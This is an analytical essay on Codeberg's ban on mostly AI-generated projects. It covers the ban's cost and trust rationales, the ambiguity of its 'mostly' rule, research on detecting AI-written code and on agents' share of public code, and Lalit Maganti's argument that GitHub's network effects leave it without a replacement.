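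Codeberg comes closest to linking authorship with cost in its description of "ghost projects". A developer working alone with an LLM can produce code as fast as a large team and may start to behave like one, running heavy CI tests on many platforms and publishing big releases every few days for a project with almost no users. Codeberg reports that some of these projects use as much storage and CI as its largest community projects, or more, and thinks donors' money should not pay for that.

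The complaint is plausible, and Codeberg isn't the only host to make it. SourceHut (2026) wrote in August that it had "material incentives" to limit vibe-coded projects because they tend to be outliers, although it gave politics and ethics as the main reasons for its own new restrictions. But Codeberg's announcement gave no figures, so readers can't tell whether a dozen projects or several thousand are responsible, or what share of the site's storage and CI they use. The member at the assembly had tried to find out roughly the same thing.

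Even if the problem is large, a rule about resource use would address it more directly. Codeberg could limit CI minutes and storage based on how many people work on a project. Such a rule would also apply to a developer who writes everything by hand but needlessly tests each commit on twelve platforms. The authorship rule does not affect that developer, but it bans a 20-kilobyte generated script that never runs CI.

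Some people nevertheless accept cost as sufficient reason for the ban. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* argues that Codeberg did the right thing because it is becoming more popular and can't risk overspending. That is a strong reason to do something about expensive projects, but a weaker reason to ban cheap ones.

Codeberg's broader economic and environmental complaints have even less to do with the rule. It argues that higher hardware prices hurt small charities and research projects, while the largest cloud companies have secure supplies. Data centres also put pressure on power and water, and already use 40% of the electricity in Frankfurt. These are reasons to oppose the AI industry, and they might persuade somebody to avoid LLMs altogether. But by the time a generated project reaches Codeberg, the developer has already used the electricity, and sending the project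 to another host won't save any. The ban could only help indirectly, by discouraging people from using AI.

### Trust and collaboration

Codeberg's deeper objection is that LLMs are making people less willing to work together. Developers used to share even very small tools, and others would find them, report bugs and improve them. Now it is often easier to have an LLM write a new tool. The developer may publish it under a free licence, but nobody else uses it and soon nobody maintains it. Codeberg fears a vicious cycle in which these programs multiply while good collaborative projects attract fewer contributors.

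Maintainers of those collaborative projects also have to deal with pull requests that take someone a minute to generate and a volunteer an hour to review. Some contributors tell their LLMs to hide signs of AI use, so reviewers become suspicious of everyone. Codeberg describes people who carefully analysed a problem themselves and were then accused of having an LLM do it.

The ban does little about this because these pull requests usually go to projects that people wrote. Someone can submit a poor AI-generated contribution to one on Codeberg without hosting a project of their own. Maintainers are in a better position to stop it, and several have already tried. Gentoo and Zig ban AI contributions altogether. Godot Engine, which makes free software for developing video games, announced in 2026 that people with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission before adding features or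 substantially reorganising code. It also prohibits vibe coding and autonomous agents. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, backs project leaders who refuse all LLM contributions, given the volume they now have to deal with.

Flathub, an app store for Linux, has had this problem itself. Its volunteers review submitted apps, and OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (2026) reports that Flathub recently changed its policy on AI-assisted code because they were overwhelmed by automated submissions. A rule about what developers can submit reduces those volunteers' work directly. Codeberg can't make the same argument for its ban because it doesn't review new repositories before accepting them.

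Trust between a project and its users is a better reason for a rule about authorship. Codeberg observes that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether a project is maintained by experienced developers or was generated by an LLM with almost no supervision. If Codeberg kept out most generated projects, visitors could be more confident that a person understood the code and would answer a bug report. A limit on storage would not provide this benefit.

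A label would provide some of the same benefit without excluding anybody. Apache, for example, recommends naming the AI tool in each commit message. A ban also gives people who want to stay on Codeberg a reason to hide their use of AI, which would make the mistrust worse. One member of the Privacy Guides forum argued that hiding an LLM's involvement is far easier than learning to do its work by hand. People could also lie on a label, so either rule would require some goodwill from users.

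The concern about abandoned software applies whether a person or an LLM wrote the code. People were publishing programs that nobody else used long before LLMs, and critics of the announcement pointed out that even some very important free software has had one maintainer and hardly any community. If Codeberg wants software that people maintain together, it could ask whether anyone is maintaining a project. LLMs may make abandonment more common, but a generated program isn't abandoned if its developer has spent three years improving it.

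### Ronacher's objection

Armin Ronacher thinks Codeberg should have chosen a clearer rule. He argues that it should say so if it wants no LLM involvement, and write rules against spam and excessive use of resources if those are what it objects to. A ban on projects that are "mostly" generated is hard to enforce and obey, because developers like Ronacher don't know how much of their own code an LLM wrote. Codeberg has left the details to its moderators. Ronacher found the surrounding discussion much more hostile to AI than the clause itself.

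Codeberg's announcement, published a day before Ronacher's essay, answers the first half of this fairly well. Codeberg acknowledges that many developers use LLMs, some for nearly all their code and others for particular tasks. Maintainers also accept generated contributions without knowing it. A complete ban would put these people in breach of the terms, including someone who had merged a single AI-written fix by accident. It would be clearer as a written rule, but moderators could hardly enforce it, and Codeberg would lose projects it wants to keep.

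A rule against spam and overuse wouldn't cover everything Codeberg cares about. Somebody could upload a hundred small generated programs, stay within every quota and never look at them again. Codeberg doesn't want to be a dump for such programs, even if storing them costs almost nothing. "We are a place for people to collaborate and improve software together", it writes. From this point of view, deciding what belongs on the site is part of its mission, and Codeberg says that changing the terms signals which projects it supports.

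This explains why Codeberg wanted more than a quota, but it doesn't fully explain why the clause is about authorship. A rule against publishing code that nobody intends to maintain would fit the stated mission better. But that rule might also exclude many harmless hobby projects that people wrote by hand and then forgot, which Codeberg may prefer to allow. If so, authorship is a convenient way to separate those projects from the large volume of generated software, though Codeberg does not give this as a reason.

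Codeberg deals with the vagueness by promising that people will apply the rule with judgment and that there will be no mass deletion. It has also published informal guidelines that consider factors the clause doesn't mention, such as whether a project has an active community. These make the ban milder and probably more sensible. But they are not part of the terms that members approved, and Codeberg calls them "early", so they don't offer the long-term reliability Ronacher wants from a host. He expects "the center" to leave, presumably meaning developers who use AI heavily but are still careful with their code.

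## Which projects does the ban exclude, and how many are there?

Read literally, the clause excludes every project that AI mostly wrote. Borisov notes that Codeberg hasn't explained how it will decide what "mostly" means. The best clue to what its moderators will do is therefore the informal guidelines it published after the vote, which are more lenient than the clause on some projects and stricter on others.

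### The informal guidelines

Codeberg says the ban is unlikely to affect projects that are maintained by an active community or have a significant history from before LLMs. The same goes for maintainers who accepted LLM-generated contributions from other people, knowingly or not, as long as the project doesn't otherwise use LLMs heavily.

Codeberg discourages some other projects but will probably tolerate them, much as it does private repositories. These are side projects and experiments that use few resources, and small tools or scripts that would be unlikely to find a community even if a person had written them.

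The remaining projects may no longer be welcome. They include projects that agents create autonomously, projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs, and projects that use far more storage or CI than their contributors could have needed working by hand. Codeberg also lists projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools for using LLMs. Owners don't have to move these projects right away, but Codeberg suggests that other hosts might suit them better.

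The same list includes users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them. The clause is about what a project consists of, so it has little to do with these users. Someone could be listed for one pull request to Gentoo, even if everything in their own repositories is handwritten.

### Four invented projects

Applying both the clause and the guidelines to some made-up projects shows where they disagree.

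| Project | Under the clause | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| An old library with recent AI-written patches | Allowed | Probably unaffected |
| A small private script that an LLM wrote | Banned, if the clause covers private code | Discouraged but tolerated |
| A one-person tool that agents build, with heavy CI | Banned | Possibly unwelcome |
| A new project with a real community, whose code agents mostly type | Banned | Probably unaffected *and* possibly unwelcome |

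Suppose the library reads PDF files, dates from 2014 and has 40,000 handwritten lines. Since 2025 its maintainers have merged patches adding 3,000 AI-written lines, or 7% of the total, so it is not mostly generated. If the maintainers then had an agent translate the whole library into another programming language, nearly every line would be AI-written and the clause would ban it, but the guidelines would still protect it because of its history and community.

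The private script is 150 lines long and renames scanned receipts. The clause forbids "sharing" mostly AI-generated projects, so it may not apply to code that only the owner can see. Even if the script were public, Codeberg would probably tolerate it.

The one-person tool is a dashboard for watching coding agents. Its developer leaves agents running overnight, tests every commit on three operating systems and publishes a large release twice a week for eleven users. It fits almost every description on Codeberg's list of unwelcome projects, and it is the kind of "ghost project" that Codeberg complained about in its announcement.

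But such projects may not be typical of vibe coding. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026), a study from November, examined 335 GitHub repositories whose owners described them as vibe-coded. Only 43.6% had files that set up CI or automatic deployment, compared with around 90% of popular projects. More than half of the vibe-coded projects therefore had no sign of automatic testing on a server, let alone heavy testing.

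SourceHut nevertheless finds that vibe-coded projects tend to have complicated CI configurations, large codebases and frequent pushes, and that developers often abandon them after using all those resources. Both can be true if a minority of these projects cause most of the load. The study counted CI files rather than minutes of computing time, so it can't show how much load that minority causes. More projects may also start to add to the load, because the share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 57.4% in 2026.

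The community project is the hard one to classify. Suppose six people started a mapping app in January 2026. They answer bug reports within a few days, debate each feature before anyone starts on it, and have attracted dozens of regular contributors. Agents generate about four-fifths of the code, and a person reviews all of it. The project should be allowed because an active community maintains it, but the ban may still exclude it because people write and maintain it with heavy use of LLMs.

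Codeberg doesn't say which of these matters more. Its condition about heavy use of LLMs applies to projects that accept generated contributions from outsiders, but not to projects with an active community. A moderator could therefore keep the mapping app because its members improve software together, which is Codeberg's purpose. Another moderator could remove it because the clause mentions only who wrote the code and, unlike the guidelines, is binding. Removal would be easier to justify legally, but Codeberg would lose a project that otherwise fits its mission very well.

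### What does "mostly" mean?

Even a moderator who wanted to apply the clause literally would need a way to measure AI's share of a project. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 lines of a weather app in 60 commits, and an agent writes 7,000 lines, including 4,500 lines of tests, in 40 commits. AI wrote 70% of the lines but made only 40% of the commits. Without the tests, its share of the lines falls to 45%. The developer also chose the features, the data format and the overall structure, so AI made hardly any of the design decisions. The clause's phrase "code written by" suggests counting lines, but Codeberg hasn't confirmed that or said whether tests count.

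Commits are the easiest of these to count, but counting them usually understates AI's share. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compared new projects with a larger set of older ones. In the older projects, the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines and the median human commit added 10. At those sizes, an agent that makes a quarter of the commits writes half of the added lines. This conversion is rough because medians don't reflect the occasional enormous commit.

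Code that both an agent and a developer have worked on has no clear author. An agent might draft a 40-line function, and the developer might then rename the variables, replace a loop and delete ten lines. Git can show which commit last changed each line, but not who came up with it. If an agent only reindents a handwritten file, Git will attribute those lines to the agent's commit.

Some agents label their commits, for example by adding a line that names the agent as co-author, but commits without such labels can't be found this way. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for these traces. In the October 2025 version, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for the agent's own account would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, because most carried the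 developer's name and mentioned Claude only in the commit message.

Many AI-assisted commits have no label. Claude Code's signature is very easy to switch off, as Robbes and colleagues point out, and other agents may never add one. Labels can also disappear by accident. OpenAI's Codex often works through pull requests that maintainers squash into a single commit, which erases the agent's name from the project's history. A moderator who relied on labels would therefore catch only the developers who are open about using AI.

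### Can software recognise AI-written code?

A detector that examines the code itself would avoid the problem of missing labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built one of the more careful ones. They started with a small language model for code and trained two add-ons for it, one on files that AI wrote and one on files that people wrote. For each token (a word or part of a word), the detector compares how likely the token is according to each add-on:

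*score = log(probability under the AI add-on) − log(probability under the human add-on)*

A positive score means the token looks more like AI's work. Some code, such as a closing bracket, is predictable whoever writes it, and subtracting one number from the other removes most of that effect. In one version of the detector, a second model then processes these scores in blocks of eight lines and combines them into a verdict on the file.

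Xu and colleagues tested the detector on 11,773 files that AI had written or changed, using recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and on 2,541 human files. They set it to wrongly flag only 1% of the human files. At that setting, it flagged 48.4% of the files with AI-written code, averaged over six ways of producing them.

The average covers large differences between types of file. On a combined measure of accuracy, the detector scored about 86 to 91 out of 100 on files that AI wrote from a specification, 61 on files that a person began and AI completed, and 50 on files where AI filled gaps in the middle. Calling every file human would score between 33 and 40. A careful developer using AI is likely to produce files of the last two kinds, which mix human and AI code.

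Different versions of the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files as AI-generated. The files came from repositories created before 2022, when few developers had AI help. The error rate was much higher for some programming languages, reaching about ten times the average for the worst one, so a host that used one threshold for every language would treat some developers unfairly.

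Still, a handwritten project with 200 files would typically have one or two false alarms, too few to make it look mostly generated. The bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues count a file as AI-involved if AI wrote any part of it, while the clause covers only projects that are mostly AI-generated. If an agent had changed five lines in every file of the PDF library, a perfect detector would flag the whole library. To tell whether AI wrote most of the code, a moderator would need reliable results for each line, and the line-level version of the detector wrongly flagged 17% of human-written lines.

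The detector also performs poorly on code unlike its training examples. On DroidCollection, a set of files assembled by other researchers, its best version caught 14.5% of the AI-involved files at the cautious setting. After training on examples from the same collection, it caught 94%. Codeberg would have to keep collecting fresh examples as new models appeared. Developers might also be able to hide a lot of generated code by deleting the comments, which are notes in the code for human readers. When Xu and colleagues ignored comments, one version's detection rate fell from 47% to 21%.

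Older detectors can fail completely. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose LLMs on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one human solution and seven from different AI tools. Two of the dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labeled almost everything AI-generated, including the human solutions. Their reported accuracy was 50%, but using them would mean accusing nearly everyone who writes code by hand.

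The best LLM in the test, GPT-5-mini, was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the code. It did much worse when Djire told it to consider the names, comments and purpose of the program first. The test was small, and tools such as StarCoder and Code Llama are old, so these results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5-mini would recognise code written by current agents. A detector therefore needs retesting whenever the models change.

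Codeberg says it won't spend significant time or resources on scanning its site automatically, which seems wise given these results. But moderators will depend mostly on what they notice and what users report. Somebody can report a project out of spite, and an innocent owner may have no way to prove that a person wrote it.

### How much public code does AI write?

Estimates of AI's share run from about 5% to more than 40%, because researchers count different things at different times. None directly measures how many projects the clause covers.

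The earliest estimate of how much code AI writes comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025), which studied Python code on GitHub. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) summarises the result: AI wrote roughly 29–30% of the Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. The share may have been higher or lower in other countries and programming languages. The estimate also predates Claude Code, which launched in early 2025, so it is probably much too low for 2026.

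Counting labelled commits gives a far smaller share. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), Claude Code made 2.6 million of the 57.8 million public commits on GitHub in the week of 16 March 2026, or 4.5%, and all AI tools together made about 5%. Claude Code's share was 0.7% in the week of 29 September 2025. The 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with AI having written nearly a third of American developers' Python functions in 2024. The two measures cover different groups of people, but much of the gap probably comes from unlabelled AI commits.

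Khosravani and Mockus also counted labelled AI commits, but only in the 315,426 projects that had at least one between December 2025 and April 2026. Excluding routine bots, AI's share of commits in these projects rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Excluding projects with no labelled AI commits makes the share higher than it would be for all public code, while unlabelled AI commits make it lower. The fourfold rise is more informative than either figure, although changes in labelling habits may explain part of it.

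The highest figures come from pull requests. According to GitHub, agents drafted 17% of them in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. EconoTimes reports that the number of agent-drafted pull requests grew roughly sixfold over that period. These figures miss undetected agents but include rejected pull requests, so a project that rejects a hundred generated pull requests adds a hundred to the total without accepting any AI-written code.

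Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, found a much lower share. Only 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub as of 1 December 2026 had a visible sign of an agent. This sample is tiny and comes from one moment, so the hour of day could affect it. It also depends on public labels, whereas GitHub can see more of the activity on its site, including in private repositories. The true share for public projects could well lie between the two figures.

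How common an agent appears also depends on whether one counts pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a collection of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex had opened 814,522 of the pull requests, but they found only 843 commits with its label. They found 850,157 commits labelled as Claude Code's, but AIDev contained only 5,137 of its pull requests. The two counts can't simply be added together, because one pull request can contain many commits and the same change can appear in both.

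### How many projects are mostly AI-written?

The share of public code written by AI doesn't show how many projects the ban excludes. If AI wrote 30% of all public code but not most of any single project, the ban would exclude no projects. If that 30% came from entirely generated projects that made up 30% of the total, and the rest were handwritten, the ban would exclude 30% of projects.

Figures for the share of projects that use AI don't settle this either. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same researchers as *Agentic Very Much!*, reports that between 15% and 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. A single configuration file was enough to count, so these ranged from projects where someone tried an agent once to projects where agents co-authored most of the commits.

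The closest evidence comes from Robbes and colleagues, who used data from early April 2026 to examine 12,794 GitHub projects created after 29 August 2025. Each had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Between 72% and 76% of these projects used coding agents, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects.

They also measured how heavily each project relied on agents, but didn't report how many exceeded 50%. About 60% of the new projects had files associated with agents. Among the projects whose commits they analysed, a quarter had AI labels on about 75% or more of their commits. If that applies to the projects with agent files, roughly 11% to 15% of all the new projects, at least, were mostly AI-written by this measure. The range depends on how many of them had labelled commits.

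Around 29% of the new projects had AI labels on more than a fifth of their commits. That is an upper limit for projects with labels on more than half, since the 29% includes all of them. So by April 2026, between about 10% and 30% of active new projects on GitHub had mostly AI-labelled commits. Only about 5% of the older projects passed the one-fifth mark, so mostly AI-written projects must be much rarer among them.

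The real share of new projects may be higher, because some AI commits aren't labeled and AI's commits are usually larger. Commits with no AI label added a median of 29 lines in the new projects, nearly three times as many as in the older ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly started writing so much more, and suspect agents wrote many of these commits. The share has probably also risen since April, given how quickly agents' share of pull requests grew by September.

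On the other hand, requiring at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code from projects at most seven months old probably favours those that use agents, because agents produce code quickly. Many ordinary hobby projects would not have qualified, so the share among all new repositories could be much lower.

Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for Codeberg. GitHub's figures are a poor substitute because long before the ban, Codeberg attracted developers who dislike AI, and because many of its repositories are older than coding agents. But even if only 1% of Codeberg's more than 300,000 repositories were mostly AI-generated, moderators would have about 3,000 projects to judge.

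The guidelines would allow many of those, since small experiments and scripts can probably stay. They may exclude more of the new projects that agents build, because so many of these are about AI. The most common topics in Robbes and colleagues' sample included AI agents and the tools that support them, which Codeberg mentions as possibly unwelcome. A few people also create a very large number of projects. During the study, one developer made more repositories with traces of agents than Microsoft did. A person like that could fill Codeberg with small programs that are each acceptable, and the guidelines don't specify how many would be too many.

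### Enforcement since July

Codeberg intended to start slowly. Its announcement said moderators would first use cases like those in the guidelines to work out how to apply the rule, rather than draw up a full list of projects to remove. It's FOSS likewise expected them to handle projects case by case as problems came up.

More than four months later, Codeberg does not seem to have published a count of removals, an account of any appeals, or a fuller explanation of "mostly". Moderators may have privately asked some owners to move their projects, and owners who agreed might never mention it. Without published decisions, the people behind a project like the mapping app can't look up how Codeberg treated a similar one.

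The best-known departure is still the Helium browser's in August. Sudhanshu K linked it to both the AI ban and the cryptocurrency ban, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more. Helium therefore shouldn't be counted as a project that Codeberg excluded for being mostly AI-written. Removing a mirror is also much easier than moving a project's main home, since the code, issues and contributors can stay where they are.

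Some owners will also leave before anyone asks them to, as Ronacher predicted, and others will never move to Codeberg. A list of removals would include neither group, so the ban could exclude many more projects than Codeberg deletes.

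## Why does Lalit Maganti say GitHub has no replacement?

Developers who leave or avoid Codeberg because of the ban still need somewhere to put their projects. Lalit Maganti thinks they have plenty of places to store code, but none that does what GitHub does. Maganti is a senior staff software engineer at Google who has worked since 2017 on Perfetto, an open-source set of tools for analysing how fast programs run. Maganti has also used Gitea to run a personal forge for years, which is what people who dislike GitHub are usually advised to do.

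### The argument in five steps

*GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* spends much of its length on the faults of particular sites, but the main argument is short:

1. Codeberg never claimed to be neutral. It always presented itself as an alternative to GitHub with a mission, so the ban was no surprise.
2. Many people were disappointed anyway. They had wanted Codeberg to be a universal alternative and the obvious place to go when leaving GitHub.
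3. Their disappointment exposes a gap, because many sites can host a repository but few can host an open-source community.
4. To fill that gap, a replacement needs a "shared social layer": accounts that contributors already have, conventions they already understand, and ways to discover projects.
5. No alternative has built this layer at anything like GitHub's scale.

Maganti objects to the common reply that Git is decentralised, so everyone should just run their own forge. Maganti does not criticise the ban, and says so in the essay's second paragraph. On what should replace GitHub, Maganti writes, "I don't think the answer has to be another centralized platform", and suggests that projects could live on many separate sites as long as something connected the people who use them.

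Maganti's own forge shows what is wrong with that reply. A stranger reporting a small bug there would have to create an account and learn how the site works and what Maganti expects from a report. Most people wouldn't bother, and Maganti admits to being one of them. The forge is fine for personal projects, but Maganti wouldn't use it for a project that needs contributions from strangers.

### Why nobody wants to move first

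A service has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. An account on a forge is more useful when it works for more projects, and a project gets more help when more people have accounts. A new forge therefore has a cold-start problem, because it has to attract users before it has enough of them to be useful.

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose 100 people run into a bug in a calendar app, and the time they are willing to spend reporting it ranges evenly from nothing to 20 minutes. Writing the report takes 5 minutes, so 75 of them will do it if they already have an account. If the app has moved to an unfamiliar forge, joining takes another 10 minutes, and only 25 will spend the full 15.

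If nine other projects these people use have moved to the same forge, each person still joins only once, so the 10 minutes average one minute per project. A report then takes an average of 6 minutes, and 70 people will send one.

| Where the app is | Minutes per report | People who report the bug |
|---|---|---|
| A forge where everyone has an account | 5 | 75 |
| A new forge, with no other project they use | 15 | 25 |
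| A new forge, with one other project they use | 10 | 50 |
| A new forge, with nine other projects they use | 6 | 70 |

The app's maintainers lose two thirds of their reports if they move alone, but hardly any if all ten projects move. Each project is therefore better off waiting for the others, so a forge that would suit all of them can stay empty.

The example also suggests that a forge needs fewer projects than Maganti implies. With *n* projects on the new forge, the share of people who report the bug is 75% minus 50%/*n*, which reaches 65% at five projects. Five related projects moving together could therefore recover most of what each would lose alone. This depends on the same people using those projects. Even a forge with a hundred thousand repositories would not help the calendar app if the app's users had no interest in any of them.

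The example spreads the sign-up time over ten projects, which assumes that people look ahead, but someone with one bug to report sees a sign-up form and 10 wasted minutes. It also assumes that every report is welcome. In *Before GitHub*, Ronacher complains that GitHub's issue tracker was designed for engagement rather than "maintainer sanity". Maintainers who get too many careless reports might welcome a small obstacle, although a sign-up form puts off careful people too.

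### Did people want another GitHub?

The first step of Maganti's argument is sound. Codeberg's bylaws, which Maganti quotes, list raising awareness of "social and philosophical questions" among the association's purposes, and Codeberg had restricted licences and private storage long before the vote. But people could have known all this and still not expected a rule about how they write their code.

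The second step is weaker, because people may have been disappointed for reasons other than wanting a universal home for open source. Ronacher worried that a democratic host "without a clear constitution" could be less dependable and neutral than a corporation. His objection would apply equally to a small host that didn't aim to replace GitHub, if it changed its rules about which projects were welcome. Other people were presumably annoyed that their own projects no longer fitted Codeberg's rules.

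Maganti has better evidence in Ghostty, which had to compare hosts because GitHub had no obvious replacement. But Hashimoto's complaint was about issues, pull requests and Actions, which a competitor can build. A forge with reliable versions of these tools might satisfy Ghostty, which is already famous enough to bring its contributors along. The social layer Maganti describes matters more to little-known projects.

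Data from Maven Central, the largest public collection of Java components, confirm the claim about scale. In *AROMA+*, Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) checked where its packages keep their source code. Of the packages with a working link in the field for source code location, 83% pointed to GitHub, and GitHub's yearly share has stayed above 85% since 2015. The data end in May 2023, before the recent departures. Use of other hosts was growing, but these were largely the Apache Software Foundation's own servers, and Apache projects often keep a mirror on GitHub.

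GitHub is even more dominant in digital art. *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026) searched Software Heritage, an archive that collects public code from many forges, and found about 1.6 million repositories related to art. GitHub hosted 99.3% of them. Codeberg hosted only 141, although it had nearly 485,000 repositories in total by April 2026, far more than in late 2025.

### How much of the social layer is left?

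Maganti mostly praises GitHub's social side as it used to be. The feed once showed projects starred by the people a user followed, and Maganti regularly found projects this way, often in areas Maganti would never have thought to search. Then GitHub redesigned the feed, and Maganti, who writes that "defaults are powerful", now almost never visits it.

GitHub has since made the feed less visible. GitHub's *Home dashboard update in public preview* (2025) describes a new home page that shows a user's recent agent tasks, pull requests and issues by default. People who turned on the preview had to open the feed on a separate page, or from a menu on their phones, though its contents had not changed. The new page is probably more convenient for someone with work to finish, but it's less likely to show them a stranger's project.

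GitHub still shows stars on every repository. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) surveyed 791 developers, and three in four said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. If people still chose projects this way, a project that left GitHub would lose a lot by leaving its stars behind.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested this with an experiment. They found 622 new Python packages with public GitHub repositories in April 2023 and randomly picked 100 to receive stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. Compared with the packages they left alone, packages starred only by acquaintances typically gained 19 more stars, and those that also received bought stars typically gained 69 more. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads, copies of the repository, pull requests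 or issues.

Developers may have learned to distrust star counts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts involved in suspected fake-star campaigns. Alternatively, 69 stars may be too few to impress anyone. The experiment is also weak evidence about the feed that Maganti misses, because the followers of the people who gave the stars had no particular interest in the packages. It tested whether a higher star count persuades people already looking at a package, while Maganti's point was that a star from the right person leads them to look at it in the first place.

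Much of that introduction happens outside GitHub. *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) asked the developers of 22 projects why their projects had suddenly become popular. Of the 14 who replied, 11 credited social media, mostly Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) followed 138 projects that appeared on Hacker News in 2024 and 2025, which gained an average of 121 stars in the first 24 hours. A few very popular projects may have raised that average, and Hacker News may not account for the whole gain, because developers often announce a new project in several places at once.

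GitHub can still add to the attention a project gets elsewhere. One developer's project in the 2016 study spent a day on the front page of Hacker News and then about a week among the top projects on GitHub's "explore" page, which brought in many more visitors. A project on Codeberg could also have reached the front page of Hacker News, but it could not have appeared on GitHub's explore page.

After people find a project, its maintainers' behaviour influences whether they join. In *Beyond Code*, Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 198 people with open-source experience about what they look for in a team. Respondents gave high priority to consistent answers in clear language and a decent tone, and to quick pull request reviews. Maintainers can provide these on any working forge. However, the researchers did not ask respondents to compare hosts, so the survey can't show that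 the host is unimportant, and it only concerns projects that people have already found.

Maganti's social layer consists of discovery, conventions and accounts. Discovery has partly moved to sites such as Hacker News, where a link can lead to Codeberg as easily as to GitHub. Conventions are fairly easy to copy, and Forgejo already offers issues and pull requests that a GitHub user would recognise. Accounts are the hard part, because someone who follows a link to Codeberg probably has an account only on GitHub. A competitor therefore has less to rebuild than the essay suggests, but good design can't supply the missing accounts.

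### How SourceForge lost its lead

SourceForge opened in 1999 and Google Code in 2006, according to *An Introduction to Software Ecosystems* (2023), and GitHub followed in 2008. Many larger projects ran their own servers. Ronacher's early projects used Subversion, an older version-control program that needs a central server, and Trac, a bug tracker. Ronacher and a friend formed a small collective to share the cost and the work. Ronacher later moved to Bitbucket and then to GitHub.

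The change was quick. According to *Github Has Surpassed Sourceforge and Google Code in Popularity*, the software company Black Duck counted 1,153,059 commits on GitHub from January to May 2011, compared with 624,989 on SourceForge, 287,901 on Google Code and 49,839 on Microsoft's CodePlex. GitHub therefore had 54.5% of the commits on these four forges, though it was the youngest by two years, as RedMonk's analysts pointed out in *What Black Duck Can Tell Us About GitHub, Language Fragmentation and More* (2011). They mainly credited its "social coding" approach, and disclosed that GitHub was a client. The count left out Bitbucket and every self-run server, so GitHub's share of all open-source work was lower. But among the Java packages that Keshani and colleagues studied, GitHub grew rapidly from 2011 to 2014 and has dominated ever since. Google Code closed in January 2016.

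So a forge with a nine-year head start can lose its lead in about three years. Scott Chacon, one of GitHub's four founders, explains how in *Why GitHub Actually Won*, an essay on the blog of GitButler, a company that makes tools for Git. He credits good timing and good taste. That explanation flatters him as a founder, and the essay's details are more useful.

Before GitHub, someone who wanted to fix a bug in a typical project downloaded the code, made the change and attached a file listing the differences to a ticket or an email. A maintainer then had to download that file, apply it and check whether anything broke. Git made it easy for contributors to work on their own copies, and GitHub provided a website for this, organised around people. Each project sat under its owner's account and could have any name, whereas SourceForge required developers to claim a unique name for each project.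 The shared identity that Maganti values began partly as a way to avoid arguments over names.

GitHub overcame its own cold-start problem with the help of developers who used Ruby, a programming language that was fashionable at the time. Its founders regularly attended Ruby conferences, and within months most of their friends there had put their projects on GitHub. Every talk at a Ruby conference then advertised the site. By December 2008 GitHub had about 27,000 public repositories, compared with just over 1,000 on Bitbucket. This fits the calendar example, because Ruby developers used one another's projects, so a new account was immediately useful to many of them.

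A challenger today would find it harder to repeat this. Chacon cites an estimate that there were 18,000 active open-source projects in 2008. GitHub didn't need to draw many people away from SourceForge, because most of the developers and projects it would eventually host came later. It also offered a much better way to contribute, while today's rivals mostly offer the same pull requests under different ownership. When Chacon demonstrated Git's branches on stage, some people in his audiences suspected him of faking them. Today's rivals can be more reliable than GitHub or have better principles, but few people will find their pull requests as astonishing.

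The precedent therefore shows that a dominant forge can lose its place, which Maganti never denied. It is weaker evidence that GitHub will lose its place soon. Ronacher thinks GitHub is slowly dying, but even he doubts that the departures so far will cause enough of a shift.

### Could coding agents make the host matter less?

Chacon ends the essay by asking what the next big change in developers' work will be. Coding agents are the obvious candidate, and they might weaken the network effect by dealing with unfamiliar forges for people. If an agent cut the time needed to join the calendar app's new forge from 10 minutes to 2, 65 of the 100 people would report the bug even if no other project had moved. The app's developers would then have little reason to wait for other projects to move first.

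For now, GitHub seems to be better supported by AI tools. *The PR Reviewer I Couldn't Buy*, a developer's account from 2026, looks at five commercial AI products that review pull requests. Together they support every significant forge except Forgejo and Gitea. A maintainer who relies on one of these reviewers would lose it by moving to a site that runs Forgejo. GitHub also lets people assign an issue to Copilot from their home page.

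This evidence is about reviewing code rather than reporting bugs, and the situation could change quickly. Connecting a tool to another forge is routine programming that agents do well, so support is probably missing more because of a lack of paying customers than because of technical difficulty. But an agent that can join any forge and file a report in seconds can also file many useless ones. Forges might respond by making it harder to join, and people would have to fill in forms again.

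### A "deliberately boring company"

Maganti says that every rival except GitLab, a commercial forge, is built around either decentralisation or a social mission. That leaves room for an ordinary business, which Maganti calls "a deliberately boring company". It would focus on making open-source collaboration pleasant and reliable, charge developers and smaller organisations directly, and grow as fast as their payments allowed. Maganti's model is bunny.net, which delivers websites' files quickly from servers around the world, rather than a start-up whose investors want it to transform programming.

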